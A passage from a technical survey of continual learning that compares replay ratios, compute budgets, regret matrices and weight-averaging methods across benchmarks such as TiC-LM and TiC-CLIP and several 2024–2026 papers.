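FedCIL fell from first to last on the digits, probably because its generator also needs training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the ten highest scores, so guessing would score 5%. On CIFAR-10, every method in the scarce setting scored between 7% and 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so those results are no basis for ranking the methods.

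When only compute was scarce, FedAvg and FOT performed best, though more complex methods could outperform them with a larger budget. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which extra computation per update rarely helped under a tight budget. But neither the scarce-resource table nor the compute test includes FedAvg with simple replay, so the study does not show that replay performs best in these conditions.

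The compute limit is also imprecise because it counts gradient steps. Most methods train a ResNet-18, but FOT uses AlexNet because its results with ResNet-18 were unstable. A step takes a different amount of compute on each network, so FOT's good result comes from an equal number of steps but not equal compute. Methods that train a generator or use distillation must split their steps equally between that work and the main model, regardless of how much compute each part takes. This overstates the compute, in FLOPs, of distillation that adds only one forward pass.

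Li, Wang and colleagues recommend distillation for devices with limited resources because it works with few stored samples. In their tests, however, they found that compute is distillation's main bottleneck, so the advice suits a device with little storage but ample compute.

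## Updating a language model with a fixed monthly token budget

The largest image stream above has 39 million photographs, few enough that a learner with a large compute budget could train on all of them. New web text, however, appears each month in far greater quantities than a language model can train on. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for this situation. Li, Armandpour and colleagues built it from 114 monthly web crawls between 2013 and 2024, published by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly downloads a large sample of the web.

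Models trained on such text go out of date. In the 2024 workshop version of *TiC-LM*, models whose data ended before 2023 had up to 45% higher noun perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 2024 than on earlier ones. Perplexity is e^loss, where the loss is the average of −ln(p) and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A 45% higher perplexity means the loss is 0.37 higher.

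### 2.9 billion tokens a month

The models have 1 billion or 3 billion weights, and their training starts with 110 billion tokens from the first month. Li, Armandpour and colleagues divide the rest of the budget equally among the other 113 months. In the runs with 440 billion tokens, this leaves 330 billion, or about 2.9 billion per month.

The subset of the crawls used for training holds about 25 billion tokens per month, so even a learner that trains only on new text sees only 12% of it. Coverage of the whole store falls from 5.8% in the second month to 0.1% in the last. In the main ImageNet2K experiments, coverage did not fall below 25%.

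The replay rule has one setting, α, which is the share of the month's training tokens that are new. The learner divides the remainder equally among all earlier months. In month t, with 2.9 billion tokens to spend, it therefore uses

new tokens = α × 2.9 billion

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α) × 2.9 billion / (t − 1)

The benchmark compares α = 1/2 with α = 1/t, which gives every month, including the current one, the same share. The table shows what each choice implies, excluding the initial 110 billion tokens.

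| | No replay | α = 1/2 | α = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens in month 114 | 2.9 billion | 1.5 billion | 26 million |
| Tokens from each earlier month in month 114 | 0 | 13 million | 26 million |
| New tokens over all 113 updates | 330 billion | 165 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Total tokens drawn from month 10 | 2.9 billion | 5.1 billion | 7.3 billion |
| Total tokens drawn from month 57 | 2.9 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.1 billion |
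| Total tokens drawn from month 114 | 2.9 billion | 1.5 billion | 26 million |

In the last round, the 26 million tokens replayed from each month are about 0.1% of what that month supplied. At these rates, replay rarely repeats a document. With α = 1/2, the learner has trained on only about a tenth of month 57 by the end. If it draws at random from everything stored, around nine tenths of the text it "replays" from that month is new to it, so replay here mainly trains the model on what the web was like at the time.

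At the prices used earlier, storing all the text, about 2.85 trillion tokens, costs around $230 a month. This is no longer negligible compared with one monthly update of the larger model, which takes about 117 hours on an A100 and costs between $160 and $430. But the learner could keep a random sample of each month's text and delete the rest, because with α = 1/2 it draws only about a fifth of month 10's text over the entire run.

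### The regret matrix

Some months of web text are harder to predict than others, so a rise in loss from one test month to another may have nothing to do with learning. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) show that raw scores can mislead. They tested two fixed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, on questions grouped by year. Both did better on later years in a test based on news articles but worse in a test of scientific citations.

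*TiC-LM* deals with this by subtracting the loss of a reference model. The reference runs are models retrained from scratch about every two years, on data from all the months available by then. If L(i, j) is the loss of the model from month i on test text from month j, and L*(j) is the reference loss on that text, the regret is

R(i, j) = L(i, j) − L*(j)

Zero means that the continual learner does as well as the reference, and a negative number means that it does better. Here is an invented example with three months:

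| Regret | Test month 1 | Test month 2 | Test month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from month 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Model from month 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Model from month 3 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Three averages summarise the matrix:

- **In-distribution regret** is the average of the diagonal (0.01 here). It shows how well each model handles the month it has just trained on.
- **Backward regret** is the average of the entries below the diagonal (0.047). It shows how well models handle earlier months.
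- **Forward regret** is the average of the entries above the diagonal (0.123). It shows how quickly models go out of date.

Backward regret can be high without forgetting, because a model can do badly on an old month that it never learned well. Subtracting the diagonal entry of the same column isolates how much the model has forgotten since that month, which is 0.043 in this example. The distinction matters for α = 1/t, where the learner sees very little of each month's data when it arrives.

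Backward regret also gives early months more weight. In a full matrix of 114 months, the first month has 113 entries below the diagonal and the second-to-last has one, so the first 34 months account for about half of the entries in the average. A method that protects the oldest text will score better on this measure than one that protects last year's.

### Results with 440 billion tokens

On held-out text from the crawls, the learner without replay fits each new month best but loses the most on earlier months. Using α = 1/t protects the earlier months well but gives the highest regret on the current month. Using α = 1/2 keeps most of that protection and fits new text considerably better.

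Combining α = 1/2 with a decaying learning rate gives the best overall result. In every run, the learning rate rises to a peak and falls again within each month. In this one, the peak also gets lower from month to month, so later updates change the weights less. The resulting models have about the same held-out loss as the retrained ones, which together used 1.16 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as much compute.

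This is good evidence that a learner can keep up with the web at very low coverage, though the reference models are weaker than the word "oracle" suggests. Together they processed less than half as many tokens as the store holds, so the continual learner matched models that were trained on a better mixture of months but also missed most of the data. But it also produced a new model every month. Retraining monthly, with as many tokens each time as the continual learner had used by then, would take about 31 trillion tokens.

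### Why equal shares stop working

The α = 1/t rule comes from an earlier benchmark, *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023), where it did very well. The benchmark uses CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions. Its largest dataset has 12.7 billion image–caption pairs from 2014 to 2022, divided into seven roughly yearly steps with an equal compute budget for each.

Their recommended method, Cumulative-All, continues from the previous year's weights and trains on a shuffled mixture of all the data received so far. If each year brings the same amount of data, new data makes up 1/t of the mixture. They also tested the α = 1/2 rule, which they call Cumulative-Equal. Half of its data is new, and the other half comes equally from all earlier years. These are their results on the "large" version of the dataset. The first two accuracy columns measure how often a model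 correctly matches images and captions.

| Method | Total compute | Earlier years (%) | Current year (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 44.7 |
| Cumulative-Equal (α = 1/2) | 1 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 47.7 |
| Cumulative-All (α ≈ 1/t) | 1 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| Cumulative-All, more compute | 1.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| Retrained from scratch each year | 4 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 53.6 |

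Cumulative-All was about a point worse than the other two budget methods on the current year, but it had the best scores on earlier years and on ImageNet. With 50% more compute, it came close to yearly retraining while still using 2.7 times less compute.

Over seven steps, equal shares still give new data a substantial share of the training, with 14% in the last step and an average of 27% over the six updates after the first. Over 114 steps, the share falls to 0.9% in the last month and averages under 4%, so almost the whole budget goes to text from months the learner has already sampled many times. How far the share falls depends on the number of updates rather than the years they span, so a team that switches from yearly to monthly updates would need to change its replay rule even if the data stayed the same.

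How much replay to use also depends on what else the compute could be used for. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* that a low replay rate is a better use of compute than a larger model, but a high rate is not. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Review*, using small collections of Wikipedia text and code, that choosing when to replay each old example can make a fixed share of replay more effective.

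The two benchmarks also disagree about the learning rate. Garg and colleagues found that lowering the peak after the first step hurt performance, so they used the same peak in every step. The share of compute used per update may explain the disagreement. Each of their updates uses a seventh of the total compute, and a low learning rate would waste much of it. A monthly update in the 440-billion-token runs uses only 0.7% of the total, and 113 such updates at the full peak learning rate could make the model gradually forget older text.

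A comparison in *TiC-CLIP* shows that starting over from random weights is not a practical alternative to continuing from previous weights when the budget per step is small. On a smaller dataset of Flickr photographs, Garg and colleagues gave two learners the same stored data and the same budget per step. The learner that continued from its previous weights reached 29.3% on ImageNet, while the one that started from random weights each time reached 5.2%.

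### Some forgetting is harmless

General web text changes slowly enough that a sample of old pages is still useful, but the effect of replay varies across narrower subjects. *TiC-LM* includes tests on Wikipedia, the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, and the documentation of two programming libraries, NumPy (for numerical computing) and PyTorch (for machine learning). Replay helped on mathematics questions and NumPy, but hurt on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on PyTorch.

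The likely reason is how fast each subject changes. A proof from 2014 is still correct, and much of NumPy works as it did ten years ago, so a model that stops seeing old pages on these subjects loses useful knowledge. PyTorch first appeared in 2016, so tokens replayed from 2013 or 2014 contain nothing about it, and pages from its first years describe functions that have since changed. Popular programming questions on Stack Overflow also go out of date as languages and libraries get new versions.

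In such domains, replay takes tokens away from recent pages, which contain most of the relevant text, and brings back advice that has become wrong. The first problem would occur even if every old page were still accurate, because it doesn't involve a conflict between old and new knowledge.

A single value of α therefore cannot suit every use of a model. Someone may prefer little replay for a programming assistant but a lot for a mathematics tutor. Backward regret also cannot show on its own whether a model has become worse for a particular user. A model that no longer predicts an obsolete PyTorch tutorial has a higher loss on old text, which makes it worse for someone maintaining old software but not for most users.

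Even on general web text, some forgetting results from changes in how pages are crawled rather than changes in the world. Thomas and colleagues found that three training datasets made from Common Crawl changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in one dataset and tripled in the other two. That year, Common Crawl started including pages within two links of the million most visited sites. A model that trains on later crawls drifts away from the earlier selection of sites, even if those sites haven't changed.

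They also measured how much the year of the training data matters. For each dataset, they trained a separate model of 411 million weights on each year, tested it on all years, and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. The result is much like a regret matrix, except that each model has seen only one year. The extra loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and it was larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. Training only on recent text therefore raises the loss on old text less than training only on old text raises the loss on recent text, which is another argument against giving all months an equal share.

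### Does forgetting make new facts easier to learn?

Equal shares may have another disadvantage, because a model that remembers every period may learn new facts more slowly. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested this with invented biographies of at least 25,000 people. Each person has six attributes, such as birthday, university and employer, and appears 1,000 times in records dated from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays never change, while employers change often. The models have between 110 million and 682 million weights. Some trained on each person's records in date order, and others on the same records in random order.

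The models trained in random order could answer questions about all years. Those trained by date answered questions about the most recent period well and quickly forgot earlier periods, but they learned new facts in 27% to 58% fewer steps. The smallest model took 51 steps to replace a previously learned fact after training by date and 88 after training in random order. An update counts as complete once the model gives the new answer a higher probability than its previous strongest answer.

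Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with an approximate law:

number of steps ≈ D / (η × A × g)

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, g is the total size of the first gradient, and A is a constant fitted once for all models. For the smallest model, training by date made the gap 1.27 times as large and the gradient 2.82 times as large. The law therefore predicts 45% as many steps, while the observed figure is 58%. It correctly predicts that models trained by date need fewer steps, because their larger gradient more than makes up for their larger gap.

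The results suggest that heavy replay has a drawback beyond the tokens it uses. They don't show that forgetting is desirable, because the test measures only how fast a model learns one fact at a time, from text that contains just six attributes per person. Zhao and Zhu also designed an ordering that preserves facts that rarely change while keeping updates to recent ones fast. Applied to replay, the same idea would mean replaying more mathematics than software tutorials, instead of applying one rule to the whole crawl.

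### Extra compute that nobody counted

*TiC-LM* also tests two alternatives to replay, distillation and elastic weight consolidation. Both take about 30% more compute per token than ordinary training, but Li, Armandpour and colleagues gave them the same number of tokens as the other methods. At equal compute, each method would have had about 2.2 billion tokens a month instead of 2.9 billion. Despite this advantage, both forgot more of the general web text than replay did, so giving them equal compute would widen the gap.

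In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg and colleagues apply a stricter standard, counting distillation at about 1.2 times the ordinary budget and marking it as exceeding the limit. On the medium version of their main dataset, distillation scored 25.6% on earlier years, no better than the 25.7% from training on new data alone. The paper's text reports a 7-point gain from distillation, which its results table doesn't support. Cumulative-All reached 36.7% with almost the same compute as distillation.

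No method in *TiC-LM* beat retraining on every test. Replay combined with a decaying learning rate matched retraining on general web text, but replay still hurt performance in some domains. An organisation that cares about one domain should therefore test performance in that domain directly.

### When new crawls contain old pages

New web crawls may repeat some old training data even when no replay is added. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) updated six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages crawled after each model's training data ended, without adding replay. Only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. Common Crawl had visited the rest before, and some of those pages were unchanged.

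The update caused little overall forgetting. Five of the six models improved on questions about news from before the cutoff, measured by a score that weights each possible answer equally. Every model's average over thirteen general tests, such as commonsense reasoning and school science, stayed within one percentage point of its average before the update. The largest loss on any single test was 6 points.

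Looking at individual questions gives a less comfortable picture. These are the changes on questions from before the cutoff, as percentages of all questions:

| Model | True/false: gained | True/false: lost | Multiple choice: gained | Multiple choice: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
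| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

An answer is "gained" if the model got it wrong before the update and right afterwards. Across 191 pairs of gain and loss figures from different models and settings, each additional answer gained went with about 0.6 answers lost. Öncel and colleagues conclude that learning and forgetting are one process, because a change to the weights that stores a new fact also disturbs old ones.

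Some of these changes are probably noise. A model that guesses on true/false questions would switch from wrong to right on 25% of them and from right to wrong on another 25% between two independent attempts, without learning or forgetting anything. The changes are mostly smaller on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. Still, a stable average can hide many changed answers, and so can an average regret near zero.

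Here too, the learning rate affects both gains and losses. The models learned little at very low rates, and at high rates the losses grew to match the gains, so intermediate rates worked best. The reported scores are for the best of two to nine learning rates per model, which makes them somewhat optimistic. When Öncel and colleagues repeated the training of two models, scores changed by up to 0.015. The average gain on questions from before the cutoff was 0.027, so the result for any single model is uncertain.

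Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting mainly to the revisited pages, which is plausible but untested. Removing those pages and training again would test this directly. They argue that nobody can build a fully separate set of new text for most models, because the training data is secret. But OLMo2's training data is public, so the experiment is possible for two of their six models.

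If they are right, the "no replay" runs in *TiC-LM* probably also included some hidden replay, since their text comes from the same series of crawls. Forgetting would then be worse on a stream with no repeated pages, such as a news archive or a company's monthly documents, and a replay share tuned on web crawls could be too low for such a stream.

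## Replay against new data and larger models

The monthly web updates had a fixed budget, so every replayed token displaced a new one. Other studies let the learner train on all its new data and add replayed tokens on top. The same run can look efficient under one rule and inefficient under the other.

Let r be the replay ratio. If the total number of training tokens D is fixed, then

new tokens = (1 − r) × D

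and replay takes no extra compute but leaves less room for new data. If the number of new tokens n is fixed instead, then

total tokens = n / (1 − r)

so 25% replay raises the compute per new token 1.33 times, and 50% replay doubles it.

### Replay in place of new data

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, used the first rule and called it compute-equivalent replay. In their example, a learner with a budget of 100 billion tokens trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

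Most of their runs started from the same model with 405 million weights, already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection of web pages, books and code. They updated it either on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources, or on 200 billion tokens of German web text. In each run, the learning rate rose back to its original peak and then decayed again. The reference runs trained from scratch on the old and new data together. Before the update, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

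| Replay | SlimPajama update: Pile loss | SlimPajama loss | German update: Pile loss | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Reference run | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

The first few percent of replay prevent most of the forgetting. In the German update, 1% replay uses only 2 billion tokens, but it removes about half of the forgetting and raises the German loss by 0.01. Going from 25% to 50% displaces another 50 billion German tokens and improves the Pile loss by only 0.09.

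For their main comparisons, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for the SlimPajama update and 25% for the German one, and these runs roughly matched the average loss of the reference runs. The German update used 200 billion tokens and its reference run used 500 billion, but the update started from a model already trained on 300 billion, so it saves compute only for someone who already has that model.

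When a model of about 10 billion weights was also updated on SlimPajama without replay, its loss on the Pile rose by 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the small model. In both models, 5% replay removed most of the rise. These are all single updates, however, and the results were poor when SlimPajama arrived one source at a time.

### One run under two rules

The German run with 25% replay trained on 150 billion German tokens and 50 billion from the Pile. Under the first rule, it is compared with the run that trained on 200 billion German tokens, which used the same compute. The replay run's German loss is 0.05 higher and its Pile loss is 1.23 lower, so replay reduced forgetting but made the model learn German slightly less well.

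The second rule compares the replay run with a run on the same 150 billion German tokens without replay. The replay run now takes a third more compute than its comparison run, and its German loss looks better because the comparison run now trains on less German text too. Replay therefore seems to require much more compute but reduce plasticity little or not at all, even though the replay run is unchanged.

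Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured both versions for one replay ratio. They updated a 12-billion-weight model on legal text, with half of the training tokens replayed from its original data:

| Run | Legal tokens | Replayed tokens | Legal loss | Rise in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 12.4 billion | 0 | 0.972 | 0.553 |
| 50% replay, same total | 6.2 billion | 6.2 billion | 0.992 | 0.024 |
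| 50% replay, about twice the total | 12.2 billion | 12.2 billion | 0.976 | 0.057 |

Doubling the budget removes most of the drop in legal performance. It also slightly increases forgetting, perhaps because the model trains on legal text for longer. Each row is a single run, so the smallest differences may be noise.

The first rule suits a learner that has more new data than it can train on, as with web text. The second suits a learner that will process all its new data anyway and can use additional compute for replay or a larger model.

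### Replay or a larger model

Abbes and colleagues studied that choice in a paper first posted in August 2025 and published in the 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents. They trained models of four sizes on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion new tokens per language and 0%, 25% or 50% replay. They kept the replay store on disk and did not limit its size.

They report two losses, each averaged over the three languages. Retained loss is measured at the end of the whole sequence, and learned loss is measured on each language just after training on it.

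| Weights | Retained: 0% | Retained: 25% | Retained: 50% | Learned: 0% | Learned: 25% | Learned: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.44 |
| 560 million | 2.90 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.53 | 2.15 | 2.06 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.20 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| 5.7 billion | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

At every size, more replay gives a lower loss, but it also takes more compute. To compare replay with model size, Abbes and colleagues plotted loss against compute per new token and fitted an inverse power law for each replay ratio. In its simplest form, this is

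loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute per new token and a and b are fitted constants.

Fitting this form to the retained losses in the table reproduces their conclusion. Going from no replay to 25% lowers the loss by about 16% on average, while spending the same compute on a model a third larger would lower it by only about 5%. Going from 25% to 50% lowers it by a further 8%, slightly less than the 9% that a model 1.5 times as large would give. The figures for learned loss are similar.

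This comparison covers only training compute. The 560-million-weight model with 50% replay takes about as much compute to train as the 1.1-billion-weight model without replay, but the smaller model has a lower retained loss (2.29 against 2.50) and takes about half as much compute per use. An organisation that expects heavy use may reasonably prefer more replay than the fits suggest.

### Reptile

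Abbes and colleagues also tested a cheap addition to replay called Reptile. After every 500 batches, the learner moves its weights most of the way back to where they were before those batches:

new weights = old weights + 0.1 × (current weights − old weights)

If a weight went from 2.0 to 3.0 during the 500 batches, Reptile sets it to 2.1.

The purpose is to make the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, as measured by their dot product. If the dot product of two gradients is positive, a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other; if it is negative, the step raises the loss on the other, which is how forgetting happens. Earlier work had shown that, for small learning rates, Reptile approximately minimises the losses on the batches minus a multiple of these dot products. It therefore favours weights at which learning from one batch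 also helps with the others.

Adding Reptile to 25% replay lowered retained loss by 0.05 to 0.17, depending on model size. Adding it to 50% replay lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.39. This range uses a corrected average of 1.90, which the paper's table gives as 2.24. Reptile adds negligible compute, about three operations per weight every 500 batches. For the largest model, 25% replay with Reptile had a retained loss of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for 50% replay without it, and used two thirds of the compute.

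It is less clear whether aligned gradients are the reason. Reptile without replay also lowered the English loss by 0.2 to 0.4 at the end of the English stage, before the models had seen another language. The same procedure, under the name Lookahead, is an optimiser for ordinary training, so part of the gain may come from better optimisation. Measuring the gradient dot products with and without Reptile would help settle this.

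The question-answering scores are too inconsistent to add much. For the 560-million-parameter model with 25% replay and Reptile, the text gives an average of 67.5, the results table gives 58.8, and the three scores in that table average 60.8.

### How far the result reaches

Four model sizes are few for fitting a scaling law, and the results don't follow one closely. Without replay, the simple power law is off by 0.17 to 0.37 on retained loss, which is usually more than the gap between 25% and 50% replay.

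Interpolating between neighbouring model sizes avoids relying on a single curve. In the table below, each larger model uses the same compute as the replay run to its left.

| Weights | Retained loss, 25% replay | Model a third larger, no replay | Retained loss, 50% replay | Model half as large again, 25% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 2.86 | 3.18 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| 560 million | 2.40 | 2.73 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
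| 1.1 billion | 2.29 | 2.32 | 2.08 | 1.99 |

For the two smaller models, even 50% replay is a better use of compute than a larger model. At 1.1 billion weights, 25% replay is about equal to a larger model, and 50% replay is worse. This agrees with Abbes and colleagues' view that growing the model is a better use of compute at large sizes, but the last row depends entirely on results from a single larger model.

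The English stage comes first, so replay during it can only repeat English text. Yet the largest model's English loss at the end of the stage was 1.90 without replay and 1.20 with 25% replay. By the usual scaling laws, a third more training text would lower the loss by only a few hundredths. The runs probably differed in something besides replay, or some of the figures are wrong.

At 5.7 billion weights, 25% replay improved retained loss by 0.38, but it had already improved learned loss by 0.37, so hardly any of the gain came from less forgetting. Replay did reduce forgetting in the smaller models. At 1.1 billion weights, the English loss rose by 0.70 over the French and German stages without replay and by 0.28 with 25% replay. A run without replay that gets a third more training on each language would be a useful control. Ibrahim and colleagues avoid this problem because they start all updates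 of a given size from the same model.

The sequence of three languages is also short. Abbes and colleagues extended it to five by adding Arabic and Japanese, but only for the 1.1-billion-weight model. The ranking of methods stayed similar, and most led to more forgetting than with three languages. With 25% replay drawn at random from everything stored so far, the model replays about 23 billion English tokens in the second stage and 7 billion in the fifth, and would replay 3.5 billion in a tenth, so a ratio that works for three languages may be too low for ten.

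Another complication is that every model got the same 100 billion tokens per language. That is about 1,000 English tokens per weight for the smallest model and 18 for the largest. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found in over 450 runs that models learn more slowly from new data the longer their first stage of training was. Their law for the loss after the second stage is

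loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and the other symbols are positive constants. As D₁ grows, the exponent of D₂ moves closer to zero, so additional new tokens reduce the loss by less. The law also fitted runs with 25% replay. Some of the large model's advantage in the language experiments may therefore come from its short pretraining relative to its size. That advantage could be smaller for current models, which often train on trillions of tokens before their first update.

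### The best ratio at a fixed budget

The best replay ratio depends on how much the old data matters. Atreya and colleagues write the goal as minimising

λ × (loss on old data) + (1 − λ) × (loss on new data)

where λ is the weight given to old data. Applied to the German results of Ibrahim and colleagues, this gives a different answer for each weight. Of the ratios they tested, 5% is best for λ = 0.05, 25% for λ = 0.25 and 50% for λ = 0.5. For the SlimPajama update, the choice hardly matters. At λ = 0.25, every ratio from 1% to 50% scores within about 0.01 of the others.

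Recent experiments mostly favour ratios between 5% and 30%, for different reasons:

- Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on simple reasoning puzzles, with five budgets from 10 million to 1 billion tokens. They found 5–10% replay sufficient to keep general knowledge, but tested no ratio between zero and 5%.
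- In the legal experiment by Thede and colleagues, 10% and 20% replay left the legal loss almost unchanged at a fixed budget and cut the rise in general loss from 0.553 to 0.125 and 0.082. Without replay, the model passed over the legal text about two and a half times, so moderate replay displaced only repeats.
- *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used 20% replay in a training stage meant to prepare models for work as agents. Raising it to 40% gave no clear benefit. Too high a learning rate damaged general abilities even with replay, and one mathematics score fell from 79.7 to 61.7.

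*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tested replay ratios from 0% to 50% when training on medical data, and found that more replay reduced forgetting but worsened adaptation. Training loss was misleading because familiar text is easier to predict. It was lowest with 50% replay, at about 1.47, compared with 2.10 without replay.

The best mixture can also change with the budget when new data is scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models from scratch on a small target dataset mixed with plentiful general text. This isn't replay, but the choice of mixture is similar. With 50 million tokens of German, the best German share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million weights and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five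 times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing a replay ratio through short trial runs, because differences between ratios appear early in training. This is sensible when the new data is plentiful. With a small new dataset, a short trial can end before the model starts to overfit, so the ratio that performs best in the trial may include too little replay for the full run.

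## When all data is kept: replay, retraining and lookup

A learner that has kept all its data can replay samples from it, retrain a model on the whole store, or search the store for similar cases each time it makes a prediction. Replay can fit any compute budget, but a fixed budget covers a smaller share of the store as the store grows. Retraining takes compute in proportion to the size of the store. A good search method takes only slightly more compute when the store doubles, as long as the learner never changes the features it searches by.

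### How much a larger store helps replay

Cho and colleagues measured how replay improves as a learner keeps more data. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten steps of ten classes and kept between 20 and all 500 training images of each old class. At every step, the learner trained on the new images and all the stored ones. The table gives average accuracy for four methods, with Cho and colleagues' own in the last column. One of them, FOSTER, doubles the size of the network.

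| Images kept per old class | Training, relative to the first row | Replay (%) | WA (%) | FOSTER (%) | Weight Space Consolidation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 48.6 | 61.3 | 66.2 | 52.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| 500 (all) | 4.7 | 77.0 | 74.1 | 78.1 | 78.2 |

With 20 stored images per class, WA, which rescales the final layer, beats replay by almost 13 points. With 200 or more, WA no longer helps. This supports the earlier explanation that a learner with a large store has little imbalance to correct. FOSTER beats replay at every store size tested, but takes four to five times as long to train.

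The experiment does not hold compute constant. The second column is based on the assumption that every store size gets the same number of epochs, which fits Cho and colleagues' report that training time grows in proportion to the store. On that assumption, a learner that keeps everything trains 4.7 times as much as one that keeps 20 images per class. Some of its 28-point advantage may come from the extra training, and measuring how much would require a run with a fixed number of iterations.

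Extra storage stopped helping sooner when Cho and colleagues trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on eight tasks in sequence, including summarising meetings and writing code. Replay scored 0.33 on average with 20% of the old data stored, 0.40 with 40%, and 0.38 with 60% or 80%. Training time with replay rose from about 315 to 449 minutes as the store grew, while training without replay took 137 minutes and scored 0.35. The scores are noisy, though. On the financial policy task, replay scored from 0.01 to 0.21 depending on the size of the store.

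One way to save compute is to replay less. In *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay*, Hickok (2025) notes that naive replay doubles the compute needed for continual learning. Hickok proposes replaying in phases, which achieves the same performance with up to 55% fewer replayed samples. If half of all training is replay, this cuts total training by up to about 27%.

### From forgetting to plasticity

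Cho and colleagues argue that when a learner stores many old images, its main problem becomes learning new classes rather than remembering old ones. It forgets less, but its accuracy on the newest classes also falls. In the last step, new images make up 74% of the training data if the learner keeps 20 images per old class, but only 10% if it keeps every old image. When it keeps them all, most of each gradient comes from images the network already classifies well.

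However, lower accuracy on new classes is weak evidence of lost plasticity. With a small store, the model is biased towards recently trained classes, which raises its accuracy on new classes and makes its plasticity look better than it is.

Starting again from random weights is a better test. Cho and colleagues compared this with continuing from the previous weights, using the same stored data:

| Share of old data stored | Continued with replay (%) | Retrained from scratch (%) |
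|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| 40% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 60% | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 80% | 75.7 | 78.9 |

When most of the data is available, a network that starts from the old weights scores about 3 points lower than one trained from scratch. *TiC-CLIP* found a large advantage for starting from the old weights, but its learners had little compute per step, while the default here is 70 epochs at every step. Old weights probably help when training is short and hurt when it is long enough for a new network to catch up.

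Cho and colleagues' mathematical explanation is less convincing. They attribute small weight updates to new and old gradients pointing in nearly the same direction, but gradients that point the same way add up to a larger step than gradients that conflict. If the updates are small, it is more likely because the network already fits the old data, which makes that data's gradients small.

### Partial resets and weight averaging

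Weight Space Consolidation changes the weights directly, without an extra loss or a second network to train. At each step after the first, it works as follows:

1. Save the current weights, then train for a quarter of the planned epochs.
2. Score each weight by multiplying the size of its average recent gradient by its average squared gradient. A high score means that the training data keeps pushing the weight strongly in one direction.
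3. Leave the top 20% of weights alone and move the others halfway back to their saved values. A weight that went from 2.0 to 3.0 would become 2.5.
4. Train for the remaining epochs while keeping a running average of the weights, and use this average as the final model.

Averaging the weights helps because training on a varied mixture makes them fluctuate between several good solutions, and their average is often better than any one of them. Averaging takes almost no compute.

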